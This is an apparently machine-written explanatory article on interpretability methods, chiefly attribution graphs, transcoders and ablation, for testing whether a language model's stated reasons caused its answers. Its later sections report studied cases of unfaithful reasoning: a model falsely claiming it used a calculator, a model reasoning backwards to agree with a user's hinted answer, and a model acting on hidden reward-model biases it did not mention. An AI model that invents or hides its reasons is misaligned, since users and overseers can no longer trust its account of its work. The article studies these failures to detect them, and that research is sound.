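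The cross-layer graph also has features for saying "sell", but these connect mostly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active nearly all the time. Lange and colleagues could not find a counterpart to the present-tense features. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model had memorized the sequence.

Some evidence suggests that the present-tense features are not just an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers steered them negatively, the model's prediction changed from "sell" to "selling", and steering had a similar effect with a licence the researchers had made up. So these features respond to a general pattern and can influence the original model's output, but this does not prove that the model relies on them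 for the MIT licence.

All the evidence from real models is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right about the licence and that the per-layer transcoders may have invented the intermediate step. They also say that a network with four inputs may be a poor guide to a language model, because lookup tables quickly become too large as the number of inputs grows. If the toy network had ten pairs of inputs instead of two, the real mechanism would need 21 neurons, while a table with one feature for each true combination would need 1,024 features. But a transcoder may have millions of features, and it only has to cover the combinations common in its training text.

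*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also reports a preliminary finding on cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper suggests that this means cross-layer connections may not be faithful to the original model. Another explanation is that some features combine the work of neurons in several layers, and so should not closely resemble any one of them.

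### A mechanism that researchers partly understand

Researchers have worked out part of the mechanism for a few tasks in full language models without using transcoders. In one such task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features would recover this mechanism.

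The features recovered some of the known mechanism. Several influential ones promoted larger numbers, and the texts that activated them most strongly often had a number about to increase. But one of the strongest promoted years after 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 as the end of a war that began in 90. Another affected the output only for starting years between 6 and 14, and a third only for the year 11. Goodfire says the narrowest features looked more like "special-case lookups" than the neurons did.

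These features resemble the lookup table in the toy network, but they are weaker evidence of a wrong mechanism. Goodfire chose them using only the prompt about 1711, which would favour features specific to 11. Combining several prompts might have produced a cleaner picture. Olah also distinguishes a transcoder that has the wrong mechanism from one that describes the right mechanism clumsily. Many narrow features could together describe a general comparison accurately, which would make the graph harder to read but not false.

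Transcoders can also do well on such a test. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found features matching these neurons in three per-layer transcoders, and removing those features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. So transcoders do not always replace a known mechanism with a different one, and they may capture a mechanism within a single layer more easily than one that involves a sequence of steps.

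### Whether a skipped step matters

Some readers of Lange and colleagues' work questioned whether the toy result is a real failure. A one-layer network could compute the same function, so a shallow account that skips a step might be satisfactory as long as it correctly predicts what the model does on new inputs. On this view, a better demonstration would use inputs other than 1 and −1, on which the transcoder and the network might disagree.

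Lange and colleagues thought the test worth considering, but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two systems could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Their answers would always match, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong about the other.

The toy network is a good illustration of this. Four simplified features like F, one for each true combination, add up to

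ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3)

This equals i on the original 16 inputs and whenever a, b, c and d are all between −1 and 1. Testing new inputs in that range would therefore never reveal the difference, but blocking e and g would. The features the transcoder learned may generalize less well than these.

Lange and colleagues' stricter standard seems to be the right one for a question about a stated reason, because that question is about whether a particular consideration was among the intermediate steps that led to the model's answer. Two accounts with identical predictions can imply opposite conclusions about this, even though either is enough for someone who only wants to predict the answer.

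Another objection was that the MIT licence example shows only that one cross-layer transcoder missed one feature in the middle layers. Lange and colleagues replied that the example supported their point, because the penalty pushes transcoders towards missing such features repeatedly. They were working on more cases. The penalty could make such misses common, but until more cases exist there is no good estimate of how common they are.

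### Reasons that name an intermediate step

Stated reasons often describe something the model would have had to work out, such as Dallas being in Texas or the ones digits adding up to 15. A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps like these. If the toy network could explain itself, it might correctly say that it answered "true" because a differed from b and c differed from d. A reader who searched the cross-layer graph for that reason would find no pathway and wrongly conclude that the reason played no causal role.

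A reason that only cites part of the input is less prone to this error. In the toy graph, a, b, c and d all still have paths to the answer, although the XORs do not. If Gemma's stated reason for "sell" were the words "publish, distribute", either graph might support it. If the stated reason were that the list called for another present-tense verb, only the per-layer graph would support it.

Cross-layer transcoders do not skip every intermediate step. For example, the Dallas graph came from one and includes Texas. A direct lookup would have needed an entry for each combination of city and question about its state, which may be too many to be worthwhile.

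The carried 1 would be much easier to skip. Whether a sum needs a carry depends only on the final digits of the two numbers, and 45 of the 100 possible combinations need one. A transcoder with 30 million features could easily have a feature for each combination that writes directly to later layers. The graph for 36+59 contains a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. If the original model then computed a carry from those digits, this feature could have replaced that step, leaving no separate node for it in the graph.

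The presence of that feature is not evidence that this happened, because the original model may need something like it too. Ameisen and colleagues show that no single neuron or transcoder feature can detect that two numbers add up to exactly 5. Each number contributes separately to the unit's input, so the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 together have the same total as those for 1+3 and 2+4. A unit that is active on both of the first two sums must therefore be active on at least one of the others. Neurons and transcoder features thus both need intermediate units that respond to more specific combinations. The toy models weaken the inference from the graph that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not carry the 1, but they give no reason to think that it did.

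Drawing the graph with per-layer transcoders as well would help. If the reason appears in only one graph, at least one graph is wrong about that step. If it is missing from both, skipping across layers becomes a less likely explanation, though both could have missed it for other reasons. Lange and colleagues also recommend looking for layers in which the original neurons are clearly active but the transcoder has few or no active features. This check would have immediately identified the second layer of the toy network.

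## Interventions on the real model

Researchers can test an attribution graph by changing something inside the real language model and checking whether the effects match what the graph predicts. The results are fairly favourable, at least for the features that appear in the graphs.

### How well graphs predict the effects of ablation

For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues used the original model to ablate every feature that appeared in each prompt's graph. They measured how much each ablation changed the downstream features, as a share of their original activation, and compared these changes with the influence between each pair of features in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.72.

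When looking for a missing pathway, the most important errors are pairs with low influence in the graph but a large effect in the model. Scatter plots for three published examples show relatively few such pairs. So if a feature for the stated reason appears in a graph but has little influence there, removing that feature will probably have little effect on the model.

Two later projects found similar agreement. *DifFRACT* ablated nodes in an image-generating model, compared 870 ordered pairs per graph, and reported a fit comparable to the one for language models. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* nudged features and checked whether others moved in the direction the edges implied. They did for nearly 100% of edges on average and for at least 95% in every graph. But this test used only the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, so it provides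 no evidence about weak or missing edges.

All these tests cover only what the substitute captured. In Ameisen and colleagues' test, both features in a pair had to be active on the prompt, and attention patterns stayed at their original values. If a consideration acted through an error node, an inactive feature or attention, it therefore could not count as a miss.

A broader test gave weaker results. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. The two models diverged further with each layer, especially in the size of the effects, and the largest transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones. A graph is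 therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain from a consideration to the answer.

Some tests are also almost certain to succeed. If attention is frozen and the intervention ends at feature B's layer, suppressing feature A must reduce B's input by the amount that their direct edge predicts. Ameisen and colleagues say that researchers get this result "for free". Researchers learn more by checking whether the change in B affects a third feature and the answer. Direct effects of this kind may account for some of the 0.72 correlation.

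### Constrained patching and negative steering

A cross-layer feature is awkward to remove because it writes to many layers. In the original model, its effect on layer 3 may be a consequence of its effect on layer 2. If researchers subtracted its contribution at each layer while the model ran, they could remove the same effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from an ordinary run, change the feature's contribution to them over a chosen range of layers, and hold the outputs at the new values. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs respond normally.

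This makes the intervention precise, but it blocks knock-on effects inside the range. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" example, the features for "Analytics" work mostly through "say DAG" and similar features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range includes those layers, the intermediate features cannot pass the change on, and the measured effect shrinks. A null result may therefore mean only that the range was too long. The researchers typically try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect. This makes a positive result look stronger, but it would also make a null result more convincing, because it would mean that none of the ranges produced an effect.

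The researchers also often push features to negative multiples of their usual activation, because setting them to zero does not change the answer enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of the mechanism. Other features, or the errors, may carry more of the same consideration, and pushing past zero compensates for what the researchers failed to remove. In the acronym example, reversing the one feature in the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the answer, while multiplying its activation by −5 had a visible one.

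Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale that helps to compare such interventions. Suppose a component has activation a on one prompt and a′ on a contrasting prompt, with average m. Setting the component to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, and −1 gives it the value from the contrasting prompt. If a feature's activation is 6 when a consideration is present and 0 when it is absent, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −1, reversing its sign is a dose of −3, and multiplying it by −5 is a dose of −11.

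Ahmad and colleagues tested neurons and similar components in four models that judged statements true or false. Other components responded roughly linearly between +1 and −1, but their response levelled off beyond −1. If transcoder features behave similarly, we can't learn what removal would do by scaling down the result of strong negative steering, which is why the chocolate answer remains hard to interpret.

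Strong steering can also change an answer by damaging the model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* controls for this by repeating the intervention on random features from outside the concept groups, with the same number in each layer. If the random features change the answer as often as the chosen ones, the result is weak evidence about the concept's role.

### Tests aimed at the reason itself

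When the graph shows no pathway from the stated reason to the answer, researchers have no obvious component to switch off. They have to start the experiment from the reason instead of the graph, which lets them detect effects the graph could not show. They can do this in several ways, which test different meanings of "no causal role".

If the reason comes before the answer, researchers can edit or delete its text to test whether doing so changes the model's output. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) edited the written calculations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, as it added two three-digit numbers. They altered a digit in one intermediate step, such as changing 511 + 30 to 611 + 30. The model's next output followed the altered digit 39.3% of the time on average. At one late step, where the model only had to copy the finished sum,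 it still gave the original number about half the time.

A changed output shows that the text contributed along some path. An unchanged final answer is harder to interpret, as Kang and colleagues found when they let the model continue writing after an edit that introduced an error. They labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73% of them and carried it through to the final answer in only 3%. In 10%, it added a step that made the false number fit, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. In the remaining 13%, it worked with the error but still gave the correct answer. Scoring only the final answers would have shown almost no effect, although the edit had visibly changed most of the continuations.

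Resampling is better suited to asking whether an effect is too small to matter. Researchers generate many continuations with the reason and many without it, then compare how often each answer appears. If an answer appears in 90 of 100 runs with the reason and 84 of 100 without it, the difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 15. With this many runs, the result is compatible both with no effect and with one large enough to matter. A model may also restate a deleted reason a few sentences later, in which case the run doesn't show what happens without it. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is to removal.

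Neither method can test a reason written after the answer. Researchers can instead swap the concept inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California. If the answer changes accordingly, the concept contributes along at least one path. If the answer stays the same, that suggests it did not depend on the swapped features, but other features may also represent the concept.

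Such a swap could test the carried 1. Ameisen and colleagues found that when they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98, as though it had added 9 to itself in the final digit. This does not test the carry, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 9 both need one. A more informative experiment would replace the features for the final digits 6 and 9 with those for 1 and 2, and leave the features for the approximate size of the numbers unchanged. The model should then answer 93 if it combines a final digit of 3 with an estimate near 92, or 83 if it adds the tens and carries only when necessary. An answer of 83 would be strong evidence for something like carrying, while 93 would be evidence against a carry that depends on the swapped features.

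In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein swapped features on a larger scale, moving them from runs that included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning into runs without them, using school maths problems. This raised the probability of the correct answer in Pythia-2.8B but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M. The useful information was spread well beyond the features that differed most between the two conditions, so a null result from swapping only a few features would not be decisive. They also trained a separate autoencoder for each condition, so a swapped feature may not represent the same thing in both. Their experiment provides more evidence about step-by-step prompting in general than about any particular reason.

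Finally, researchers can change the fact that the reason cites and run the whole model again. This tests whether the answer depends on that fact at all, without needing a feature that represents it, because the effect can travel through error nodes, attention or inactive features. In the chest-pain example, researchers could add to the prompt that tests had already ruled out an acute coronary syndrome. If the model still asked about chest pain, its answer probably did not depend on that possibility. If it asked about something else, the condition mattered, but it would still be unclear whether it mattered because it is dangerous or because it affects the diagnosis.

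*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits a fact stored in the model's weights rather than given in the prompt, and compares attribution graphs from before and after the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by about 0.06, while neither changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. The transcoder had been trained to imitate the unedited model, so its errors grew where the edit took effect. Comparing the two models' answers is therefore better than checking whether the reason disappears from the second graph.

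### Two routes to the same answer

A null intervention can mislead even when it works as intended. Suppose a model can reach an answer by route A or route B, and that either is enough. Let a and b be 1 when the corresponding route is working and 0 when it is not. The answer's score is

4 + 6 × max(a, b)

and the best competing answer has a score of 7.

| Routes working | Score | Does the model give the answer? |
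|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | Yes |
| A only | 10 | Yes |
| B only | 10 | Yes |
| Neither | 4 | No |

The model needs at least one of the two routes to give the answer. Removing just one from the normal run changes nothing, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly dismiss both.

If the stated reason works through A and an unrelated consideration works through B, then removing the reason would change nothing, even though the reason does contribute through A. If both routes depend on the stated reason, removing it would have an effect, and the experiment seemed to show otherwise only because it disabled one route. Changing the fact behind the reason would disable both routes and lower the score to 4.

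An attribution graph could do better than ablation here. For these inputs, a network can compute max(a, b) as ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). Both units are active when both routes are working, so a complete graph would show paths from A and from B to the answer. The lack of an effect from ablation is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a pathway that appears in the graph.

Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, starting with neither route working and restoring one of them, which here raises the score from 4 to 10. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that removal identifies all the routes when a step needs every one of them, but not when any one is enough. Restoration has the opposite weakness, because if the answer needed A and B together, restoring only A would do nothing. Researchers therefore need both experiments.

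Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference between the two experiments as an interaction:

effect of removal = effect of restoration + interaction

For route A, this is 0 = 6 + (−6). The negative interaction means A matters less when B is working. In real models, the interaction can be large. Rankings of attention heads by the two methods correlated at 0.996 on a grammar task in GPT-2 small, where the contrasting prompts differed by a single word. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task about completing a sentence with a name, where the prompts were less similar. A test of a stated reason should therefore change as little of the prompt as possible.

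### Self-repair

In the example with two routes, both are active from the start. In some models, however, a component contributes more after researchers remove another. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer and partly made up for the loss. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done, although the researchers had expected at least as much.

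In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured self-repair in GPT-2 small using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads contribute heavily to the model's prediction of "Mary". The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one was 2.57 in the normal run, and removing all three heads reduced it by only 0.28, or about 11%. Removing them also raised the contribution of eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the original three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

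Removal alone would greatly understate what the three main heads did in the normal run. If a stated reason worked through such heads, its effect could easily seem too small to matter. But the compensation was incomplete, as it was on average in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, so self-repair is more likely to shrink a measured effect than to reduce it to exactly zero.

An intervention can also make a reason that played no causal role look as if it did. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup may be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until something else fails. If a consideration could affect the answer only through a dormant backup, it had no effect on the actual answer. Removing the main route and then the backup would show only that the consideration could have supported the answer.

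Ahmad and colleagues argue that many components were already opposing the removed signal, and that removing it ends their opposition rather than switching them on in response to damage. Of the 81 components they tested downstream of the neurons that carried much of a true/false judgement, 52 behaved this way. Suppose a reason adds 6 points to a score through one path, and also causes another component to subtract 2. Removing the reason lowers the score by 4, which is the correct net effect but underestimates the 6 points that the first path contributed.

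Both kinds of compensation may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. The backup heads responded more strongly, while the suppression from another group of heads fell towards zero. Both sides of the dispute find that removing a path can understate its contribution, and this finding matters more for testing a stated reason than the dispute does.

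### When the measured effect is exactly zero

Random sampling also complicates tests on written reasoning. If a researcher changes one sentence and lets the model continue, the answer may change because later random choices differ. A natural remedy is to use the same random draws in the original and edited runs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows what this can and cannot establish, using a simple chain of steps like those of an AI agent that looks something up and then acts on it.

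When the original and changed runs use the same random draws, changing an inert step has exactly zero effect, because everything that influences the outcome stays the same. A nonzero effect therefore proves that the step was not inert, but changing a step that matters can also have zero effect.

In Mahale's chain, a retrieval step returns 0 or 1. A later step copies this result with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two results.

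| Later step | Outcome if retrieval returns 1 | Outcome if retrieval returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In roughly one run in ten, the later step reverses the result, and changing the retrieval has no effect on the outcome because its direct contribution and its contribution through the later step cancel. If the researcher holds the later step fixed and resamples only the retrieval, the outcome shifts by 0.25 on average, so the retrieval does contribute. Repeating the first experiment more times with the same draws would not reveal this contribution, because the zero is not due to sampling noise.

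Using fresh random draws doesn't solve the problem either. In this chain, it gives the inert first step exactly the same average effect as the retrieval, because it redraws everything after the changed step.

The exact cancellation depends on the two paths having equal weight, and Mahale found no exact zeros at any other weight tested. Repeating the test on varied prompts should therefore expose most cancellations of this kind, but it would not expose two redundant routes present on every prompt. A test can also return zero because it never changed anything. If the model writes the same sentence every time, resampling cannot reveal that sentence's effect, so researchers should report how often the resampled step differed.

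### When the test changes the mechanism

More troublingly, Kang and colleagues found that in the addition experiment the model sometimes seemed to rely less on a written step because they had edited it. They investigated this effect most closely at the second intermediate sum, where it was especially strong.

Kang and colleagues first inserted the altered information at different depths instead of editing the text. The model mostly used the altered information when they inserted it between layers 5 and 19, but mostly used the original number when they inserted it earlier or later. They suggest that the early layers detect inconsistencies, so later layers can draw on other information. By the last layers, the model has already determined its output.

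They then returned to edited text and set where the model attended. They ran it on 20 other, unedited sums, recorded its attention patterns, and imposed them on the edited problems. As a control, they also imposed patterns from edited versions of the 20 sums.

| Attention during the test | How often the model followed the edited number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Copied from unedited problems | 73.3% |
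| Copied from edited problems | 14.7% |

The control makes it unlikely that imposing borrowed attention patterns alone produced the difference. Apparently the edit caused the model to attend elsewhere, so the ordinary text-editing test understated how much the model relies on the step in unedited text. The 73.3% figure does not cleanly measure normal reliance either, because it comes from another artificial intervention. The experiment also covers only one model and an easy task, in which the model can still see the original question and recover the correct sum without the edited step.

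Freezing attention, as Ameisen and colleagues did, stops the model from compensating in this way, but it also hides the effect of any stated reason that works by directing attention. A researcher who finds no effect with attention frozen should therefore repeat the test with it free, and vice versa.

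## Studies that compared stated reasoning with attribution graphs

The best-documented comparisons between a model's stated reasoning and its attribution graph come from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku calculations whose steps are easy to check. If a graph contains a pathway that the model did not mention, and an intervention confirms it, then something other than the stated reason helped cause the answer. This is often confused with showing that the stated reason did nothing, which requires evidence that no pathway leads from that reason to the answer. Without that evidence, both may have contributed.

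### The square root and the two cosines

Lindsey and colleagues compared three prompts for which the model wrote out its steps. One required the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, and the other two required cos(23423), which it cannot compute, at least not directly.

In the square root example, the model's stated reasoning and the attribution graph both include computing the square root of 64. Because that step is present in the graph, the graph shows that the stated reasoning contributed to the answer, even if the graph is incomplete. The graph may omit other influences that the model didn't mention, so it doesn't show that the stated reasoning was the only cause.

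In one of the cosine prompts, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, so this is false whatever the graph contains. The graph can instead help show whether the model did any calculation at all. Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign that it did and think it was guessing. They call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth.

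Any undetected computation need not be a full calculation. For instance, the model might favour certain digits because it has learned how cosines are distributed. Ignoring the sign, about 29% of angles have a cosine that begins 0.9, and only about 6% have one that begins 0.0. A model that had learned this pattern would guess better than chance without calculating the cosine of 23423, and it would be wrong to say that the truth had no influence on its answer.

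The calculator case therefore gives only weak support to either conclusion. The graph does not identify a definite alternative cause, and the claim that no calculation took place rests on the fact that the graph does not show one. Most of the support for that claim comes from outside the graph. Computing the cosine of a five-digit number takes many steps, and the model has a limited number of layers in which to do them before it must write the next digit.

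### The answer that followed the hint

In the remaining cosine prompt, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and gotten 4. The problem involved multiplying the cosine by 5. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product 4, so it appeared to confirm the user's result.

In the graph, the intermediate value 0.8 depends on the suggested answer, 4. Features for the 4 combine with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to activate features that represent dividing 4 by 5, which promote the digit 8. The features for 5 receive input from the number in the user's question and from the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it, which Lindsey and colleagues call motivated reasoning.

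They tested the account by inhibiting each main group of features in the original model, which weakened the features downstream of that group. Inhibiting the features for saying 8, or those for getting 0.8 from 4 and 5, made the model less likely to begin its response with 8. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 also moved the response away from 0.8. The usual doubts about strong steering apply, but all these results went in the predicted direction.

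Lindsey and colleagues then changed the answer that the user suggested, and the model consistently wrote a chain of reasoning that ended at the new suggestion. When they did the same with the square-root prompt, the model always worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct result, although it sometimes second-guessed itself.

This test is the main reason the hint case is stronger than the calculator case. It runs the whole original model with a different prompt, so it does not depend on a transcoder, feature labels or a complete graph. The square-root prompt also serves as a control, showing that the model does not simply repeat any number a user suggests.

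A value that changes to match each new suggestion cannot come from the angle alone. Checking the arithmetic would have been less informative. If the angle is in radians, the cosine of 23423 is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so someone who looked it up might have concluded that the model had done the calculation.

So there was clearly another cause. Whether the stated reason had no effect depends on which part of the reasoning is meant. The model's stated reasoning implied that 0.8 came from the angle, but the results with varied hints make it unlikely that the angle had much influence. A more direct test would keep the hint at 4 and change the angle. If the model still wrote 0.8 for angles with very different cosines, the angle would explain little about why it wrote that value.

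The written 0.8 can help cause the final 4 even if the hint produced it. The model may have multiplied the 0.8 by 5, or it may have copied the 4 straight from the hint. A graph for the digit 8 cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it traces only what came before that digit. One test would be to change the written 0.8 to 0.6 and leave the hint alone. A final answer of 3 would show that the model used the written step, while a final answer of 4 would suggest that it relied on the hint, or that it noticed the change and corrected it.

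Lindsey and colleagues also do not establish why the model used the hint. They suspect that features related to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or to the use of hints played a role, but they cannot test this with their graph because it treats attention patterns as fixed. They describe the example as somewhat artificial. They also began with a clear guess about what they would find, so an auditor who did not already suspect the hint would have a harder job.

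### The explanation of 36+59

In the addition case, the model wrote after answering that it had carried the 1, while the graph contains one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its final digit. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as in a bare arithmetic prompt.

Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which produces the estimate near 92. A feature for a second number ending in 9 activates the feature for 6 plus 9, which produces the final digit.

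There is good evidence that the model uses the final-digit pathway, and some of it comes from text that does not look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 plus 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature has much the same effect in the citation as it seems to have in the sum.

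Lindsey and colleagues asked whether the model could describe the methods it used, and concluded that it apparently could not. The graph contains two pathways, and the model's explanation omits the approximate one. That omission supports their conclusion even if the model also did some carrying. The example is weaker evidence that the stated procedure had no role, because that claim requires showing that the model did no carrying.

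Even if the two pathways are enough to produce the answer, that doesn't rule out a carry also contributing. A reader could argue that they leave nothing for a carry to do, because the final digit and a rough estimate within 5 of the true sum together determine the answer. For example, if the estimate is 92 and the final digit is 5, the answer is 95, which is 3 away from the estimate, rather than 85, which is 7 away.

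It is also unclear how different the two methods are. The tens digits of 36 and 59 represent 30 and 50, which add to 80, so an estimate near 92 must include some contribution from the ones digits. Carrying likewise lets the ones digits affect the tens. The model's explanation looks wrong as a list of steps, since the graph contains no separate 1 that moves from one column to the next. But it is more accurate than generally thought as a loose account of why the answer is in the nineties and not the eighties.

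### A motive the model did not mention

Some of the strongest evidence for an unstated cause comes from a model whose training documents described supposed biases of reward models. One of these biases led it to recommend chocolate for soup. When asked to name some top law schools, it listed five and then added that anyone who witnesses a crime should call 9-1-1 immediately. According to those documents, reward models favour such advice whenever the law comes up.

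Lindsey and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from the point where the list ended. The model mentioned 9-1-1 in 42% of them and voting in 56%. In the graph, the bias features acted together with features for law to change the subject. After the researchers inhibited the bias features, mentions of 9-1-1 fell to 6% and mentions of voting to 0%. In a similar test, inhibition reduced the probability of an unrequested rhyme about the model's own poem from about 48% to about 12%.

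The model did offer a reason of sorts, that it is important to report crimes to the authorities. Nobody tested whether this consideration contributed to the response. It may well have, since the graph also contains features for reporting suspicious activity and medical emergencies, and the bias features activate them. The hidden motive seems to work partly through the kind of consideration that the model presents to the user, so finding the motive gives us little reason to conclude that the consideration played no causal role.

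### Hesitation that a model can do without

Hu and colleagues used graphs to trace why a reasoning model writes words such as "Wait", but their evidence about whether this hesitation matters comes from removing it. When they deleted the features behind it from their transcoders, responses were less than half as long, and accuracy did not fall on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its responses and reduced accuracy only slightly.

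This suggests that much of the hesitation was unnecessary on average. A few instances of "Wait" could still have led the model to catch a mistake, since an average can hide them. Even a complete graph of how the model came to write "Wait" could not have settled this, because it would show only the causes of the word and the question is about its effects.

### A classifier that looks for mistaken steps

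Lindsey and colleagues suggested that the attribution graphs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning might differ in ways a program could learn to recognize. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used a method called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) to test a related idea, that the graphs of correct and mistaken steps differ in this way.

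CRV uses per-layer transcoders to build a graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes, then prunes the graph to its most influential parts. It summarizes the pruned graph in statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their activations, the influence of error nodes, and how densely the nodes connect. A classifier made of many small decision trees learns from these statistics to predict whether the step is correct.

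Zhao and colleagues' labels concern correctness, not faithfulness. For two sets of artificial problems, one in Boolean logic and one in arithmetic, they kept a label only when a larger language model and an automatic check agreed on it. For GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, they relied on the larger model after checking a sample of its judgements by hand.

The study compared CRV with methods that use the model's output probabilities and methods that use its internal activations. The scores below are the percentage chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would score 50.

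| Task | Share of steps that are wrong | CRV | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 |

CRV detects errors better than the other methods on every task, so the graphs contain information about errors that those methods missed. But individual warnings are unreliable because errors are rare. At a threshold that catches 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, CRV also flags 37% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag about 114 of the 120 wrong steps and about 3,660 correct ones, so roughly 97% of its warnings would be false alarms.

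The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. It scored 57.04 on GSM8K after training on arithmetic, and 45.77 on Boolean logic after training on GSM8K, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of its performance. CRV seems to learn patterns specific to each task rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning.

One of CRV's statistics is the length of the shortest path from any word in the prompt to the output. Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that a long or missing path is a strong sign that the model is ignoring its instructions or context, which is close to inferring from a missing pathway that a stated reason played no causal role. Their results give this hypothesis little support. Leaving out all the statistics about how the graph is connected, including this one, lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.47 to 90.89, while leaving out the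 statistics on the influence and activation of individual nodes lowered it to 88.31. The experiment did not test the path statistic separately, and the other statistics may contain some of the same information. Because CRV measures paths in the pruned graph, a missing path might only mean that pruning removed it.

On arithmetic, CRV did best with a graph for the last token of a finished step. A graph from just before the step scored lower, at 85.95. By the last token, the model has already written the numbers, so its activations can reflect a mistake visible in the text. This helps catch errors, but testing whether a reason helped produce a number requires a graph for the number itself.

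In Zhao and colleagues' most persuasive example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers used the graph to find a multiplication feature that was unusually active in the last layer. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is good evidence that the feature contributed to the mistake.

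### CIE-Scorer and how it measures a mismatch

Shen and colleagues published CIE-Scorer in May 2026, and it is meant to measure faithfulness itself. For each sentence of a model's reasoning, it selects a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and that would change what follows if replaced. It traces a graph back from the last of these tokens, keeping only the features at the selected tokens. A neural network then converts the graph into a short list of numbers that represents the model's computation for that sentence.

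CIE-Scorer represents the written sentence by averaging the model's activations over the sentence's tokens at one middle layer, and a second small network converts the average into the same format. CIE-Scorer then links the sentences in order and by similarity, building one structure for each kind of representation. It finds the best match between the two structures and calculates how far apart they are. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

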